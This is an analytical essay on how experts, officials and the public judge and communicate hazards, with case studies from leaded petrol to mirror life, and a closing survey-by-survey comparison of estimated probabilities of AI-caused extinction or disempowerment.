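A finding had lost its caveats in much the same way in the United States in the 1920s. In October 1924, tetraethyl lead, a new petrol additive, poisoned workers who were making it at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey. Five died and dozens became ill, some with hallucinations. Newspapers called the additive "loony gas", and several cities and states banned it.

The US Surgeon General appointed a committee, which spent seven months examining 252 garage workers and drivers. In January 1926 it found no good grounds for a ban on leaded petrol. But it warned that wider use might create hazards it hadn't seen and that slow, less obvious diseases might appear later. It wanted the government to keep studying the question. Congress never paid for this, and for about four decades most of the research came from scientists funded by the lead and petrol industries.

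The committee had looked for illness in men, but the main victims turned out to be children, because lead can reduce their intelligence at doses that cause no visible illness. Between the late 1970s and early 1990s, as refiners took lead out of petrol, the average level in young American children's blood fell by about three quarters, though food companies also stopped using lead solder in cans over this period. The newspapers had been right to worry about leaded petrol, but they had feared that motorists would go mad like the workers, and had worried about the wrong people.

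### The L'Aquila earthquake

In the first three months of 2009, nearly 250 small earthquakes shook the area around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. A laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, alarmed residents by predicting earthquakes from measurements of radon gas. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, called the government's commission on major risks to a meeting in the city on 31 March. Six days later, an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

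*At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) reports that before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, told journalists that the situation posed "no danger" and that scientists considered it favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. He also agreed when a journalist suggested that everyone should have a glass of wine. Two scientists who attended the meeting later told prosecutors that they strongly disagreed with the idea about energy release, and the official minutes don't mention it. The minutes do record the seismologist Enzo Boschi saying that a repeat of the city's disastrous 1703 earthquake was unlikely but that nobody could rule it out.

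The scientists also bore some blame. According to the minutes quoted in *Communicating earthquake risk to the public* (Alexander, 2014), another member, Franco Barberi, concluded that there was "no reason" to consider a series of small shocks the precursor of a strong one. But there was some reason, because a study of three other Italian areas by Giuseppe Grandori and colleagues had found that about 2 percent of medium-sized shocks in such a series came a few days before a major earthquake. The seismologist Thomas Jordan told Physics World that the chance of a major earthquake near L'Aquila that week was no more than about 1 percent. That is low, but the chance after a medium-sized shock can be hundreds of times higher than in an ordinary week.

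The commission also spent little or no time on what residents should do, although Barberi had led a survey that found more than 550 vulnerable masonry buildings in the city. *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake*, in Times Higher Education, reports that a local councillor thanked the scientists for statements that would let her reassure the public. A wiretap later suggested that reassurance was the purpose of the meeting. Rosen (2014) reports that Bertolaso had called the meeting a "media move".

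Many local families had a rule of sleeping outdoors after a strong tremor. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, grew up with it, but when a magnitude 3.9 shock struck on the evening before the earthquake, he persuaded his wife and daughter to stay inside because of what officials had said, and both died. If Grandori's figure applied to L'Aquila, a family that slept in the car for a few nights after every medium-sized shock would do so needlessly about 49 times out of 50. That may be worthwhile for a family, but evacuating a city of 70,000 on the same odds would be much harder to justify. Giuliani's predictions were less useful than the old rule. He warned of an earthquake centred on Sulmona, about 70 kilometres away, and if officials had believed him, they might have sent people from there to L'Aquila.

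In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison. Two years later, appeal judges cleared the scientists but held De Bernardinis, the spokesman, responsible for 13 of the 29 deaths in the case and cut his sentence to two years (Scientific American, *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*). Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals and his reduced sentence in 2015 (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015). The scientists could still have given poor advice, since doing so is not necessarily a crime.

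### Airborne COVID-19

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) stated as fact on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". It said the virus spread mainly in droplets that are too heavy to hang in the air. People could protect themselves from such droplets by washing their hands and staying a metre or so apart, but if the virus also floated in much smaller particles, they would need ventilation and good masks as well.

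The WHO was more careful in a scientific briefing from the same week. It noted that an analysis of 75,465 Chinese cases had not reported airborne spread, but acknowledged that some hospital procedures could put the virus into the air. The Chinese analysis was weak evidence because people close together can infect each other through either droplets or airborne virus, and investigators would usually have attributed such cases to droplets.

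There was already evidence that the virus spread through the air. On 10 March, 61 members of a choir rehearsed in Washington state. They used hand sanitiser and avoided hugging, yet 53 of them, including the person who probably brought the virus, fell ill and two died. In early April the physicist Lidia Morawska and 35 other scientists appealed to the WHO to take airborne spread seriously, and in July 239 scientists supported an open letter. The WHO then conceded that airborne spread was possible in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms, but it didn't clearly describe it as a normal way to catch the virus until 2021. Soumya Swaminathan, its chief scientist at the time, said in 2022 that the WHO should have described it that way much earlier.

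This time the spokesmen were only partly to blame. They overstated what the advisers had written, but the advisers also held to their view for months. Many of the advisers specialized in hospital infection control, while Morawska and her colleagues included people who study how particles move through air. Both groups were experts, but the WHO gave more weight to the one that knew less about the disputed point.

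### Alarms that proved wrong

In January 1976 a new strain of influenza infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions of people. According to Hansen and Tickner in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), American health officials feared a repeat because new strains had always led to major epidemics. Popular theories also held that these epidemics came every 11 years and that deadly strains returned after 60 or 70 years.

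One member of the official vaccine committee suggested making a vaccine but storing it until the disease spread. The committee never properly discussed this, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate everyone. In a British experiment, researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed only minor symptoms. Officials knew this but went ahead and vaccinated 40 million people. The epidemic they feared never came, and they stopped the programme in December because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It affected about 1 in 100,000 to 200,000 of those vaccinated, or 200 to 400 people, compared with fewer than 1 in a million of the unvaccinated.

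The decision may have been right even though the prediction was wrong. The government set aside $135 million for the programme, and the 1968 pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion and killed about 33,000 people. If vaccination could have prevented half of that financial cost, the programme was worth the money as long as the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 7 percent, even without counting the lives saved. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the decision was an overreaction, given what scientists knew. The failure to consider storing the vaccine is harder to defend.

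In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took most silicone breast implants off the market after reports that they caused connective tissue diseases such as lupus. Its commissioner, David Kessler, said that manufacturers had not shown the implants to be safe. Juries and many patients went further and concluded that the implants were dangerous, and lawsuits drove the manufacturer Dow Corning into bankruptcy in 1995.

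By then Sherine Gabriel and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic had compared 749 women who had implants with 1,498 who didn't. Five women with implants and ten without developed connective tissue diseases, which is the same rate. With so few cases the study couldn't exclude even a doubling of the risk, but larger studies followed, and in 1999 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine found no convincing evidence that implants cause these diseases. The FDA allowed the implants back on the market in 2006. Doctors have since found that some textured implants can cause a rare lymphoma, but the lawsuits were about a different danger.

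### Counting false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collected 14 histories of hazards such as asbestos, for which it dates the first clear warning to 1898. Governments had acted too late in every case. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions but received none they considered suitable. According to PreventionWeb, five stories in the second volume (2013) show the benefits of responding quickly to a warning.

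Hansen and Tickner wrote their chapter for the second volume to fill the gap. They searched the literature, interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that someone had called false alarms. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk didn't exist. Four cases met this test, and the table shows how they classified all 88.

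| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones, breast implants, electromagnetic fields |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
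| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, a disease of maize |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between". Their count depends heavily on their criteria, though. Four out of 88 is 5 percent. The fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false by any ordinary standard, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. Adding all 11 unregulated alarms would raise the share to 17 percent, and if the 32 unsettled cases also proved harmless it would be 53 percent. (Some of these hazards were certainly harmful. The unregulated group includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.)

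The criteria also make it easier to confirm a risk than to dismiss one. Acid rain counts as real because it damaged some highly sensitive forests, even though most forests showed no known damage. An alarm can therefore be greatly exaggerated and still count as real. To dismiss a risk, scientists have to rule out every plausible way it could cause the feared harm. BSE is on the list as an alleged false alarm, and the evidence is judged unsettled, although more than 170 people had died by 2013.

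Public fear was not the main cause of most of the four confirmed false alarms. Officials and scientists started the alarms about swine flu and maize. Regulators proposed banning saccharin after it gave rats bladder cancer, but the public fought the ban. Scientists now think the mechanism that caused the cancer in rats doesn't apply to people. Food irradiation was the only case in which consumers' reluctance did much to keep a safe technology out of use, but regulators had first withdrawn a permit because of experiments on animals.

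The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *But Is It True?* (1995). He and his students reexamined the research behind well-known environmental alarms and judged most of the alarms false, unproven or greatly exaggerated. Seven of his cases are among the 88, and Hansen and Tickner classify five of those as real risks: acid rain, global warming, the pesticide DDT, and the chemical contamination of Love Canal in New York state and Times Beach in Missouri. They consider the evidence unsettled on a 1959 scare about weedkiller on cranberries, and treat Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, as a trade-off between risks.

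Wildavsky was wrong about global warming, but the evidence on Times Beach partly supports both sides. The US government bought out the whole town in 1983 because of dioxin in the soil. Dioxin does cause cancer, but Vernon Houk, the federal health official who had recommended moving people out, said in 1991 that the evacuation now looked unnecessary. The response to a real hazard can be excessive, so a single verdict on each case doesn't distinguish between the hazard and the response.

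### What an error rate would require

Neither collection can show how often officials or alarmed citizens are wrong, because both consist of cases that were already famous. To see how much they leave out, suppose researchers list 1,000 suspected hazards, record whether officials warned or reassured people about each, and check 30 years later which were harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
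| Officials warned | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Officials reassured | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 900 reassurances, 20 were wrong, or about 2 percent. But those 20 were 40 percent of the 50 harmful hazards. The 2 percent rate is relevant to whether a person should believe a reassurance, while the 40 percent rate is relevant to whether the system protects people. Likewise, 70 percent of the warnings were false, but officials raised false alarms about only 7 percent of the harmless hazards.

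A book like *Late Lessons* takes most of its cases from the 20 missed hazards, and a book like Wildavsky's concentrates on the 70 false alarms. Hardly anyone writes about the 880 hazards that officials correctly dismissed. Without counting those, nobody can calculate how often a reassurance is wrong, however carefully the published cases were studied.

Successful warnings can also be mistaken for false alarms. Suppose that in 15 of the 30 cases in which officials correctly warned, people took precautions and nobody came to harm. Researchers who saw only the outcomes would count these as false alarms and put the share of false warnings at 85 percent instead of 70. To avoid this, they need to know what would have happened without the warning, which they can sometimes learn from another country. The FDA did not approve the sedative thalidomide for sale in the early 1960s, and its caution might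 have looked excessive if about 10,000 babies elsewhere had not been born with severe malformations.

Researchers would therefore have to list the hazards before anyone knew the outcomes, for example by taking every chemical that a regulator reviewed in a given year. They would need to record, preferably as probabilities, what the scientists, the committee and the spokesman each said, because the three often differed in the cases above. They would also need a comparable place where people took no precautions.

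Grandori's work on Italian earthquakes offers a rare, partial version of such a record, because his team counted the shocks that led to nothing as well as those that came before a disaster. By their count, if officials warned people after every medium-sized shock, about 98 percent of the warnings would be false alarms. The remaining 2 percent doesn't measure the share of major earthquakes this policy would miss, because some strike without any smaller shocks beforehand.

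## Which hazards worried scientists more than the public?

Experts sometimes worry more than the public about a hazard. In 1986 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked roughly 75 of its managers and specialists to compare 31 environmental problems, and it published their judgments in *Unfinished Business* (1987). They rated as serious several problems that hardly worried the public, and gave a fairly low rating to the problem that worried the public most.

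### Waste sites, indoor air and radon

The group judged the risks of cancer, other harm to health, damage to nature and economic damage separately, and didn't combine them into one score. In EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), group member Frederick Allen compared these judgments with opinion polls from 1984 to 1986. The table shows some of the results.

| Problem | EPA staff's rating | Public's rank out of 15 |
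|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | Medium to low | 1 |
| Chemical plant accidents | Mixed, or medium to low | 3 |
| Exposure to pollutants at work | High for health | 6 |
| Pesticides in food | High to medium | 7 |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | 10 |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | 11 |
| Genetic engineering | Mixed, or medium to low | 12 |
| Global warming | High for nature and the economy, low for health | 15 |

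The staff knew how much waste sites worried people, so they checked that rating twice. They agreed that some sites were very dangerous, but few people lived close enough to be harmed. The public seems to have known this too. In the polls, 76 percent called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem, but only 16 percent thought any toxic waste was near enough to threaten their own health. Allen pointed out that the staff had deliberately ignored whether people consented to a risk or could control it, so some of the disagreement about waste was about what counts as risk.

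EPA staff ranked indoor radon and workplace carcinogens as the top cancer risks, according to *EPA's perspective on risks from residential radon exposure*. The agency estimated that radon in houses might contribute to roughly 20,000 lung cancer deaths a year. Allen's list of 15 problems ranked by the public doesn't include radon, but the public ranked indoor air pollution low, which suggests that radon didn't worry them much either. A 1987 study by Reed Johnson and Ralph Luken supports this inference. Householders in Maine who had learned how much radon was in their homes tended to underestimate the danger, and those with more radon were no more likely to do something about it.

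Other experts thought the EPA was exaggerating. One specialist quoted in SNM Newsline's *EPA Guideline for Indoor Radon Levels Evokes Response from Nuclear Medicine* (1987) objected to upsetting people with a blanket claim of 20,000 deaths. A 1991 article from the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, complained that the evidence came largely from uranium miners, who had also breathed in harmful dust.

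Later research answered most of this complaint. In 2005 Sarah Darby and colleagues combined 13 European studies of ordinary homes, with 7,148 lung cancer patients in total. They found that the risk of lung cancer rose by about 16 percent for every 100 becquerels of radon per cubic metre of air. The EPA now estimates that radon causes about 21,000 deaths a year. Only about 2,900 of these are among people who never smoked, because radon and smoking together are much more dangerous than radon alone.

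### Nanotechnology

In 2007 nanotechnology had caused no famous accident, and most Americans knew little about it. For *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (2007), Scheufele, Corley and colleagues put identically worded questions to 1,015 American adults and 363 American nanotechnology scientists. The scientists came from a pool of about 1,000 whose recent papers had at least five citations. Response rates were about 40 percent for the scientists and 31 percent for the public.

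Of the seven possible harms in the survey, scientists worried more than the public about two, new health problems and pollution. More than 30 percent of scientists were concerned about health problems, compared with 20 percent of the public, and 20 percent of scientists were concerned about pollution, compared with 15 percent of the public (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists*). The public worried more about the other five: loss of privacy, use by terrorists, an arms race, loss of jobs and self-replicating robots.

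Chance alone could produce a gap of almost five points in samples of this size, so the result on pollution is weak, though the result on health is firmer. Ignorance of nanotechnology can't fully explain why the public worried less about these two hazards, since the same people worried more than scientists about jobs and privacy.

Most of the scientists were not worried about health either, and they expected more benefits from nanotechnology than the public did. Scheufele said the scientists were claiming only that nobody had done the research, not that there were problems. This fits the later survey by Beaudrie and colleagues, in which developers of nanomaterials were less worried than regulators, because a developer can be less worried than a regulator and still more worried than the public.

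### Climate change and pandemics

Allen thought the public would rank global warming much higher if more people knew about it. Almost everyone in the United States has now heard of it, but a large gap between scientists and the public remains. In 2014 the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science and 2,002 American adults. Of the scientists, 87 percent said climate change was mostly due to human activity, compared with 50 percent of the public. The scientists were also more likely to call it a very serious problem (77 percent, compared with 33 percent of the public in a 2013 Pew survey).

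Many of those scientists worked in unrelated fields, and specialists agree even more closely. In a 2021 survey by Krista Myers and colleagues, 98.7 percent of 153 climate experts said the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. When Pew asked Americans a similar question in 2023, 46 percent gave human activity as the main cause. Both questions were about the cause of warming, not how dangerous it is. But a person who thinks warming is natural has less reason to expect that cutting emissions will prevent harm.

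The evidence on pandemics is less clear, because hardly anyone asked specialists and the public the same questions before 2020. Specialists did give warnings. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, described a real threat of a fast-moving respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. Public concern rose and fell with the news. In November 2014, when Ebola had barely reached the United States, 17 percent of Americans told the polling firm Gallup that it was the country's most urgent health problem, but almost nobody said so a year later.

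But knowing more about disease didn't always make experts more worried. In 2005 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues asked two groups how likely the H5N1 bird flu virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. The typical answer was 15 percent among medical experts and 60 percent among experts in other fields. The virus didn't start spreading that way, which counts slightly in favour of the medical experts. Professional risk managers ranked pandemics and infectious diseases only eighth among emerging risks in a 2019 survey by the insurer AXA, then first a year later.

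### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned an experiment that could have put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape, settle in people and give them cancer. Berg postponed the work, and in July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked researchers worldwide to hold off on the experiments that seemed most dangerous.

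In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to end the pause and match precautions to the danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would still have to wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines in 1976.

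The fear now looks excessive. Nobody is known to have started an outbreak with recombinant DNA. Infectious disease specialists concluded in 1977 that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* couldn't cause an epidemic, even with added genes. In 1979 NIH researchers reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. By the early 1980s the NIH had exempted most experiments from its rules, so strict precautions can't explain the good record since then. James Watson, who helped discover DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but soon regretted it.

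One reason for the mistake may be that most of the scientists at Asilomar were molecular biologists. They knew how to move genes around, but most had never studied what allows a microbe to spread between people.

The pause is easier to defend than the fear, because it lasted about seven months and nobody yet had the results that later reassured people. Berg argued decades afterwards that it had also earned the public's trust. The guidelines lasted much longer. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards but remove administrative requirements for low-risk research.

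### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things use only one form of each of their main building blocks, with left-handed amino acids in their proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024 a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in *Science* against doing so.

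They fear that a mirror bacterium could multiply in people, animals and plants because immune receptors and digestive enzymes might not fit its molecules. These receptors and enzymes work by fitting the shapes of other molecules, as a right-hand glove fits a right hand. Viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it either. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, add that it might spread faster than society could produce countermeasures. The immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, one of those who gave the warning, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that an escape could be "devastating for the entire world".

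Since then the warning has become policy in some places. Participants at a 2025 conference marking Asilomar's 50th anniversary signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it wouldn't pose severe risks. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In July 2026 the United States barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms, in a footnote to its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy doesn't ban privately funded work. Doing so would require a new law. No government had outlawed the research by September 2026, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

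Scientists don't all fear mirror life. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), the synthetic biologist John Glass says "pretty much everyone" agrees with that title. But one scientist interviewed in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) doesn't take the threat seriously at all, because nobody has come close to making a mirror organism. Another, the materials scientist Richard Robinson, says nobody knows whether one could survive outside very controlled conditions.

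The fact that nobody has come close to creating mirror life is a poor reason for calm. The scientists who gave the warning also said that it was impossible with current technology, and Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, thinks scientists might manage it in ten to 30 years. Stopping a project is much easier before anyone has built a career on it. Robinson's doubt about whether a mirror bacterium could survive matters more. It would struggle to use most of the sugars and amino acids in nature, because they have the wrong handedness. It could live on simpler nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol, but nobody knows whether it would find enough of them to spread.

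Immunologists and ecologists helped to make the argument about mirror life, which gives it an advantage over the fears of 1974. They can also test parts of it without building the organism, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins. But nobody could safely check the main prediction, that a mirror bacterium would spread out of control.

### What these hazards share

The public may worry less about some dangers because they aren't vivid. Radon has no smell or colour, its victims die one at a time of lung cancer, which usually has another cause, and no company put it in their homes. Allen gave similar reasons for the public's low ranking of indoor air pollution, and thought global warming seemed too distant for people to imagine. Nanotechnology fits too, since losing privacy or a job is easier to picture than a particle damaging a lung.

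Another explanation is that people need technical knowledge to see some dangers. This fits recombinant DNA and mirror life much better. Both are easy to picture once described, but hardly anyone outside the field could have thought of them. Parker and colleagues say that few people beyond specialist circles have heard of mirror life, so it would be misleading to call the public calm about it.

The two explanations predict different reactions to information. If people lack only knowledge, telling them about the danger should worry them. This happened in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, when residents learned that Harvard planned recombinant DNA experiments and the city council suspended the riskier ones. After months of study, a panel of residents recommended allowing the work with a few extra safeguards, a position close to the scientists' own. Lack of knowledge can't fully explain the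 response to radon in Maine, where householders learned how much they had and still did little.

Some cases fit neither explanation. Pandemics are vivid enough to be the subject of films, and people don't need scientific training to know about the influenza of 1918. They may stop worrying about pandemics when years pass without one. Pesticides in food don't fit either. EPA staff were more worried about them than the public was, although the public had long known about them and the students in *Rating the Risks* ranked pesticides fourth out of 30 hazards.

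Climate change fitted both explanations in 1987 but no longer does. Americans have seen many pictures of fires and floods, and they can easily find out what scientists think. The remaining disagreement follows political lines, and Kahan found that it was widest among the people most inclined to reason carefully. More vivid pictures or better explanations of the science are unlikely to remove it.

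### What scientists gain and lose by warning

A warning can bring scientists attention and money. A researcher who says nobody has studied a risk may hope for a grant to study it. Concern about mirror life has already led to some funded activity. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to hold a workshop on it.

But some of the people who warned about recombinant DNA and mirror life stood to lose by it. Berg gave up a planned experiment, and he and his colleagues brought years of regulation on their own field. The US government awarded nearly $4 million in 2019 for research towards mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was working towards a mirror cell, but she stopped after studying the dangers and joined the warning. Because she gave up her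 own work, her decision is better evidence of sincerity than the signature of an immunologist who never planned to build a mirror cell.

Scientists who issue warnings can also risk more than losing a project. Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, told colleagues on 30 December 2019 about a new illness that resembled SARS. Police reprimanded him for spreading rumours, and he died of COVID-19 five weeks later. In a 2023 survey of 468 climate scientists by the campaign group Global Witness, 39 percent said they had suffered online abuse because of their work. Scientists who had been abused may have been more likely to reply, so the true share could be lower. If fear of such treatment keeps worried scientists quiet, counting public warnings will underestimate how many experts are worried. The count will be too high where raising the alarm helps scientists win grants.

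A scientist whose warning goes against her own interests, as some AI researchers' warnings do, is probably sincere, but she can still be wrong. Berg and his colleagues had good reason to hope that their experiments were safe, yet they overestimated the danger.

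## What do AI researchers, safety researchers, forecasters and the public expect?

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers typically put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 5 to 10 percent. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, typically gave less than half a percent for extinction by 2100. Leaders in AI safety typically gave 25 percent in 2026, but for a broader set of outcomes. The figures differ partly because the groups disagree and partly because they were asked different questions.

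### The main surveys

The figures for AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They invited about 20,000 authors, and 2,778 took part. Each was randomly assigned one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause this, some the probability that they would cause it within 100 years, and some the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause it. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but the results were not yet out when she defended its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

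The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or other dangers. They forecast both extinction and "catastrophe", which the tournament's organiser defines in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* as the death of at least 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period.

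The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its first 339 experts were computer scientists, AI company employees, economists and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. In May and June 2026, the experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe in two scenarios (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

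Surveys of AI safety researchers are much smaller. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He published their answers as *Existential risk from AI survey results*. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave estimates.

The table gives medians and, where available, means. All the figures for outcomes are percentages.

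| Group | Number (response rate) | Outcome | By when | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 (15%) | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | No limit | 5 | 16.2 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 661 (15%) | The same, because humans can't control AI | No limit | 10 | 19.4 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 655 (15%) | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 100 years | 5 | 14.4 |
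| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | – | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3 | – |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | – | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38 | – |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | – | AI catastrophe (10% die) | 2100 | 12 | – |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | – | AI catastrophe (10% die) | 2100 | 2.13 | – |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Panel (about 7%) | AI catastrophe (10% die), slow progress | 2100 | 2 | – |
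| LEAP experts, 2026 | Panel (about 7%) | AI catastrophe (10% die), rapid progress | 2100 | 10 | – |
| AI safety researchers, 2021 | 44 (38%) | Future drastically less valuable because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | No limit | 30 | 40 |
| Safety and existential risk leaders, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25 | 34 |

The tournament offers the cleanest comparison, because its AI experts and superforecasters answered the same questions at the same time. The experts' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters'. But not all good forecasters give low estimates. In 2022, Samotsvety, a group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, estimated a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100.

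The figures for safety researchers are the hardest to compare with the others. A future can be drastically less valuable than it might have been even if everyone survives, and the 2026 question covered nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. Most people at that meeting had also chosen their careers because they thought such risks were serious. Bensinger's results were high even for the field. One reader who compared them with about 15 earlier estimates ranked them around fourth highest.

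Individual researchers' public statements vary even more. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That assumption matters because someone who held this view but also saw an 80 percent chance of a slowdown that removed the danger would put the overall risk at only 14 percent.

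### Why the numbers differ within one group

The tournament experts' median was four times higher for the death of a tenth of humanity than for extinction, and the superforecasters' was nearly six times higher. The term "disempowerment" broadens the outcome in a different way. One person at the 2026 meeting put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not even be bad. Another didn't count it as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. Grace concedes that her survey can't show how much of the researchers' 5 percent is for literal extinction.

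In the survey of AI researchers, the mean estimate was 16.2 percent and the median was 5 percent. Ten researchers who answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 48 and 70 percent would produce the same mean and median. The two highest answers make up almost three quarters of the total, but lowering both to 20 percent would leave the median at 5. Neither the mean nor the median measures how widely researchers disagree. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of those surveyed, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

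The 100-year limit made surprisingly little difference. The question with no limit should get higher answers because it also covers later events, but its mean was only slightly higher (16.2% against 14.4%) and the median was the same. The researchers may have thought that nearly all the danger lies in the next century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

Their answers about control suggest that many weren't calculating carefully. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, since people could also use it to make weapons. The question about control should therefore have got lower answers than the first question, but it got the highest of the three. Because the questions were randomly assigned, it's unlikely that the people who received this one were more worried to begin with. Naming a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

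Worried researchers may also have been more likely to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discussed the survey alongside effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that only 10.3 percent of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or very little about them also gave a median of 5 percent.

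This is a good answer to the charge that campaigners produced the result. But if people who have barely considered a question give the same median as everyone else, 5 percent may just be a convenient way to say "unlikely". However, Grace found that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

LEAP has the same selection problem, and its organisers measured it. Of the experts who replied, 28 percent had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14 percent of those invited, and 8 percent worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18 percent of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave the overrepresented groups less weight and found their main results hardly changed. Weighting can't correct for differences they didn't measure, such as a dislike of forecasting.

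### Percentages and "1 in X"

The format in which people give a probability can matter far more than any of this. In a survey connected with the 2022 tournament, researchers asked members of the public for probabilities in the form "1 in X", after giving examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. According to AI Impacts, their estimates of extinction risk were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than with the ordinary format, a difference that would turn 5 percent into roughly 1 in 20 million.

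Grace knew of no other study that had found this effect, so it is not well confirmed. She also doubts that it explains the AI researchers' answers, because someone who believes the chance is 0.0001 percent and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. This is reasonable if people already have a number in mind and only need to round it, but many may not have one until someone asks. As with Fischhoff and MacGregor's two questions about influenza, they may then construct an estimate from the question's wording.

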